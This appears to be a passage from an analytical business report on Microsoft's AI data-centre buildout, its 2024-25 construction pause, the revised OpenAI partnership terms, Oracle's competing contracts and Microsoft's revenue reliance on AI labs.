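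Customers wanted more than Microsoft could supply throughout this period. In April its finance chief, Amy Hood, expected shortages to last at least through 2026. In July she called the imbalance "relatively extreme" and said that Microsoft quickly sold any extra capacity it got from its existing machines. By that measure, Microsoft had built too little. Its pause on some data-centre projects in 2024–25 probably contributed to the shortage, though a lack of components would have limited a bigger programme too.

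The shortage also makes revenue a less reliable guide to how much to build. When Microsoft sells all the capacity it has, its revenue mainly measures how much it built, so Nadella has to judge unmet demand from orders and prices. Azure's growth also depends on how Microsoft divides scarce chips between Azure, Copilot and research.

Microsoft's caution has helped protect its cash. Free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and buying buildings and equipment, fell from $25.7 billion in July–September 2025 to $5.9 billion in the next quarter, then recovered to $15.8 billion and $19.6 billion over the following two quarters. Hood expects it to stay positive in fiscal 2027. Herrera reported that Meta's cash position had turned negative by October. Microsoft lost sales by being cautious, but it could fund its expansion from its own business.

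### The overbuilding Nadella expected

The cheap capacity Nadella looked forward to had not appeared by the summer of 2026. Hood cited prices on the spot market, where companies rent computing at short notice, as a sign that capacity was scarce. She gave no figures, but her remark suggests that these prices were high or rising. More expensive components also added about $25 billion to Microsoft's planned spending for the year.

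By the November 2025 interview, Microsoft was already leasing AI chips from Nebius, Lambda and other neoclouds, newer companies that rent them out. When Dylan Patel asked about these deals, Nadella said Microsoft would take neocloud capacity wherever it had demand but not enough chips of its own. In February he had predicted a glut of capacity that would benefit Microsoft. That forecast was for 2027 and 2028, so it could still come true, but for now Microsoft is renting in a seller's market.

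In July an analyst asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry overbuilt. Hood said it could delay fitting out new buildings and slow its purchases of chips and servers, which are the largest cost and arrive fairly quickly. Nadella added that everyone was reading a book called *1873*, named for the year when the collapse of an American railway financier set off a panic. He expected ups and downs, and said Microsoft had to "run an efficient railroad".

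Hood's plan would limit the damage from a downturn only for equipment Microsoft had not yet bought. Microsoft would still own the chips it bought in fiscal 2026, which would lose value every year, and still owe rent on capacity leased at 2026 prices.

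## Why did Microsoft choose a flexible fleet over supplying all of OpenAI's computing?

A company loses less on ageing chips if it can use them for other work. Nadella calls a fleet of data centres fungible when Microsoft can switch it between training and inference, between models and between customers. He gave this flexibility as a main reason for slowing construction in late 2024 and letting other companies supply much of OpenAI's computing.

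### What has to stay flexible

Fairwater 2, the Atlanta data centre, has about five million network connections, because chips that train a large model together constantly exchange data. Scott Guthrie said it offered about ten times the computing used to train GPT-5. But Nadella told Dwarkesh Patel that Microsoft would change how it used the site over time. After a training run, the same chips can generate data for the next model or answer users' requests.

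When an urgent job arrives, scheduling software stops a less urgent one and starts the new job on the freed chips. A training run stopped this way can resume later from its last checkpoint. Nadella thinks such software separates a hyperscaler from an old-fashioned hosting company. He said that better software had raised tokens per dollar and per watt by five, ten or perhaps 40 times for some GPT models.

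Microsoft has much less of this control over bare-metal capacity, which is machines it rents out with little added software or service. The customer decides what runs on them, and Microsoft can't stop a lab's training run to free machines for a bank's chatbot.

Nadella also wanted to avoid building for one model design. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few parts of the model. This changes how data moves between chips, and he feared that another such breakthrough could make a network layout obsolete. He was similarly cautious about Microsoft's own chips because, he said, every model runs on Nvidia's, but a company that designs its own has to create the demand for them.

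林 (2026), in *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*, reports that Microsoft's fleet now uses Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft chips. According to Microsoft, its Maia 200 chip was running both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own by July 2026. A mixed fleet makes Microsoft less dependent on Nvidia, but it complicates scheduling, because engineers have to adapt software written for one kind of chip before it runs well on another.

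New chips can also need more power and cooling than an existing building was designed to provide. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips draws roughly 120 kilowatts, and in March 2025 Nvidia announced that a rack of its planned Rubin Ultra chips would draw 600 kilowatts. Nadella therefore wants to add some capacity for each generation instead of building everything to one specification.

Dylan Patel asked why location should matter once agents work for hours at a time, since nobody would notice a slightly slower connection. Nadella agreed that longer tasks would change where Microsoft builds. But an agent still needs its storage nearby, and some customers' data has to stay in their region. Microsoft created the EU Data Boundary to keep European customers' data in Europe, so spare chips in Texas may not help a customer in Germany.

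### What one chip generation can cost

Suppose, using invented figures, that Microsoft buys a $10 billion cluster and writes it off over five years, at $2 billion a year. Power and staff cost another $0.5 billion a year, and customers pay $3.5 billion a year. The cluster would make a profit of $5 billion over its life.

After two years, a new generation of chips halves the price of the same work. Customers then pay $1.75 billion a year, and the cluster loses $0.75 billion in each of its last three years. Overall, it loses $0.25 billion instead of making the expected $5 billion profit.

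If Microsoft instead spent $5 billion at the start and $5 billion on the new chips two years later, the second purchase would do as much work as the whole original cluster. If prices fell no further and each purchase cost $0.25 billion a year to run, Microsoft would earn about $2.4 billion in total, but it would turn away $3.5 billion of sales in the first two years.

The larger early purchase can still pay off in a shortage, because customers who can't get new chips keep paying for old ones. It can also pay off under a long contract, because a customer that agrees to pay $3.5 billion a year for all five years bears the cost of the price drop. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that most of its GPU contracts already covered the chips' useful life, according to Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

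This complicates Nadella's case against relying on one big customer. A long contract with OpenAI would protect Microsoft if its hardware became obsolete, but Microsoft could lose money if OpenAI couldn't pay. Nadella objected to contracts with a "limited time horizon", which can end while the supplier is still paying for buildings and power connections.

### The pause

Dylan Patel said in November 2025 that Microsoft had been on course to overtake Amazon as the largest provider of computing infrastructure by 2028 at the latest. But in the second half of 2024, it stopped work at some sites and gave up others it had planned to lease. Google, Meta, Oracle and in some cases Amazon took them.

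In February, soon after the interview, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two data-centre operators. In March they estimated that it had dropped about two gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over six months, and linked this to Microsoft's decision not to take on more of OpenAI's training. Microsoft answered that it might adjust its pace in some areas but would keep growing, and that it still planned to spend $80 billion that year. In April it confirmed that it was slowing or pausing some early projects, including a $1 billion plan in Ohio.

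Dylan Patel's firm had forecast that Microsoft would have 12–13 gigawatts by 2028, but by November 2025 the firm expected only about 9.5. Microsoft added one gigawatt in April–June 2026. At that rate, building the 2.5 to 3.5 gigawatts lost to the pause would take between seven and eleven months.

Nadella said Microsoft "didn't want to just be a hoster for one company" because it expected OpenAI eventually to run its own infrastructure. He also expected much of Microsoft's profit to come from the storage, databases and ordinary processors that customers use alongside AI chips. He was willing to rent bare-metal servers to a few labs, as long as this didn't crowd out everything else.

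### Could Microsoft have used the capacity itself?

Dylan Patel pointed out that Microsoft could have built the extra 3.5 gigawatts without giving them to OpenAI. Azure, Microsoft 365 and GitHub Copilot could all have used them. This is the best objection to the pause, because wanting to avoid dependence on OpenAI doesn't justify building less for everyone else.

Nadella replied that he might want the capacity in India, Europe or the United Arab Emirates, and that he would rather spread it over 2027 and 2028 than buy it all at once. Nvidia had started releasing new chips faster, and he did not want four or five years of depreciation on a single generation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had advised him to get each generation working as fast as possible. Nadella said that in Atlanta, Microsoft needed about 90 days from receiving the equipment to running a customer's work on it.

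But Microsoft's rentals from neoclouds did not fit this explanation well. Its $9.7 billion contract with IREN (formerly Iris Energy) is for GB300 chips in Texas, and committed Microsoft to one chip generation there for five years. Its $17.4 billion contract with Nebius is for a site in New Jersey. Microsoft was therefore short of capacity in the United States as well as abroad.

Renting spared Microsoft the work of finding land and power, and the owners keep the risk of what happens to the buildings after the leases end. Demand may also have grown faster than Microsoft could have known in 2024. Still, the rentals suggest that it gave up sites it would later have wanted.

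### How the OpenAI contract changed

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and by 2023 was its exclusive cloud provider, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The companies have since loosened the arrangement three times.

| Date | Where OpenAI can get computing | Who can offer OpenAI's API | Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology |
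|---|---|---|---|
| By 2023 | Microsoft only | Azure only | Exclusive |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declines first | Azure only | Through 2030 |
| October 2025 | Anywhere, plus $250 billion of new Azure purchases | Azure only until AGI, with some exceptions | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI |
| April 2026 | Anywhere, with Azure as primary cloud | Any cloud | Through 2032, non-exclusive |

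In January 2025, Microsoft kept its exclusivity on OpenAI's API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software, but replaced its exclusivity on new computing with a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI now had to offer Microsoft new computing contracts first and could go elsewhere if Microsoft said no. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plan to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training.

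In October 2025, Microsoft gave up that right, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (Microsoft, 2025). After the restructuring, Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, so it can still gain when OpenAI grows by using other companies' machines.

Two weeks later, Nadella explained the division to Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel. He said OpenAI could run ChatGPT anywhere, but its API was "Azure-exclusive". Dylan Patel asked whether OpenAI and Salesforce could train a model together and run it on Amazon's cloud. Nadella said they would have to use Azure, with a few exceptions such as the US government.

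Both statements were out of date within six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could serve all its products on any cloud. SiliconANGLE reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the same day that Amazon would offer OpenAI's models within weeks. New OpenAI products still have to appear on Azure first, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Nadella's statement that Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's models for seven more years still holds, but other companies can now obtain the same rights.

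In return, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of progress toward AGI. But the April change may hurt Nadella's strategy more than the loss of computing contracts did. He wanted Azure to serve many ordinary companies, and they had a good reason to choose it when it was the only large cloud with OpenAI's API.

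### The business Oracle took

Oracle took much of the work that Microsoft declined. Dylan Patel expected Oracle's computing capacity to grow from a fifth of Microsoft's to more than Microsoft's by the end of 2027, with gross margins of 35%. He said Microsoft had created a new hyperscaler by refusing this business. Nadella wished Oracle well, noted that Microsoft was one of its customers, and said he was planning for the next 50 years rather than the next five.

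In the largest contract, reported in September 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. Microsoft still had its right of first refusal then, so it could presumably have claimed at least part of the work. The contract averages about $60 billion a year, which would bring in about $21 billion of gross profit at a 35% margin.

Oracle had not yet shown that it could earn this much. In October 2025 The Information reported that Oracle had made a gross margin of only about 14% on renting out Nvidia chips over three months. Oracle then told investors to expect 30–40% on AI data centres once they were running. Microsoft's cloud business had a margin of 65% in April–June 2026, but that figure includes Office subscriptions, so it does not show what Microsoft would have earned from the same contract.

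Oracle also had to borrow heavily before OpenAI's payments arrived. It spent about $10 billion more than its operations brought in during September–November 2025, and in February 2026 it announced plans to raise $45–50 billion that year from lenders and shareholders. The OpenAI contract was worth more than five times Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2025, while OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft equals about nine months of Microsoft's revenue. If OpenAI failed to pay, Microsoft would lose a great deal of money, but Oracle could have trouble repaying its debts.

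### Flexibility during a shortage

A flexible fleet helps most when demand moves from one use to another. In 2026 Microsoft was short of capacity for nearly everything, so it had little chance to show that it could find new uses for chips after a customer left, but it could still choose who got them. 卜's *微软CEO深度访谈* reports that in June 2026 Nadella told Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, that selling raw GPUs to new AI labs would have been "easy money" and that Microsoft had refused.

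Azure's other customers did not get all the remaining capacity, because Microsoft gave Copilot chips ahead of them, as Stanciuc reported in July. This may be sensible if Copilot earns higher margins. But a company that can't get capacity on Azure may go to Amazon or Google, and Nadella says he wants such customers.

Dwarkesh Patel had raised a more basic doubt about these customers in November 2025. If AI models keep improving, ordinary companies might buy their intelligence directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, leaving the labs as the only large buyers of raw computing. Nadella repeated his argument that AI chips alone are not enough. Microsoft's results offer some support for this. In July 2026 Microsoft reported that revenue from PostgreSQL, a database service, had grown 55% in a year, and that 80% more of its customers were also using Foundry.

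### How much Microsoft still depends on the labs

Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI has nevertheless grown. The $10 billion figure for July–September 2026 comes from Microsoft's quarterly filing, according to dasTECHNO. Comparing it with the $24.1 billion for the whole previous fiscal year gives these shares:

| Revenue from OpenAI as a share of | Year to June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
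| Microsoft's total revenue | 7% | 11% |
| Microsoft's cloud revenue | 11% | 16% |
| Azure's revenue | up to 24% | up to 30% |

The last two rows assume that Microsoft counts everything from OpenAI as cloud or Azure revenue, so the true shares may be lower. In July Microsoft told investors that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue came from customers other than frontier labs. That is consistent with the table, but the cloud total includes Office subscriptions, which make its computing business look more diversified than it is.

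OpenAI accounts for an even larger share of Microsoft's future business. Remaining performance obligation, or backlog, is revenue from signed contracts that a company has not yet recognised. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* reports a backlog of $392 billion in September 2025. The backlog rose to $625 billion in December, after OpenAI's new commitment, and OpenAI then made up 45% of the total, or about $281 billion.

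Microsoft stressed that the other 55% of its backlog had grown by 28% in a year, Statementdog reported. But that part also included business from other AI labs. Anthropic had agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of Azure computing. If the December backlog included that full amount, the backlog excluding OpenAI and Anthropic grew by about 17%.

The trend has since moved slightly in Nadella's favour. Microsoft reported a backlog of $678 billion in June 2026 and said all of the growth since March had come from customers outside the frontier labs. By September the backlog was $677 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. New contracts were adding only about as much to the backlog as Microsoft was recognising in revenue from old ones.

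Nadella has consistently preferred a broad mix of customers to a few large ones. In October 2025 he told analysts that whenever Microsoft turned down business that was too concentrated, he felt better the next day, as Millward reported. A year later he contrasted the slow work of selling to many companies with having "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you". He said the latter could produce a few quarters of growth but was "not a business", according to Millward.

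He made this remark on the call for the quarter in which OpenAI supplied 11% of Microsoft's revenue. He also said that Microsoft would still take very large deals "as long as the pricing is right". Anthropic's latest commitment is one such deal, so the labs' share of Microsoft's revenue could keep rising unless spending by its other customers grows as quickly.
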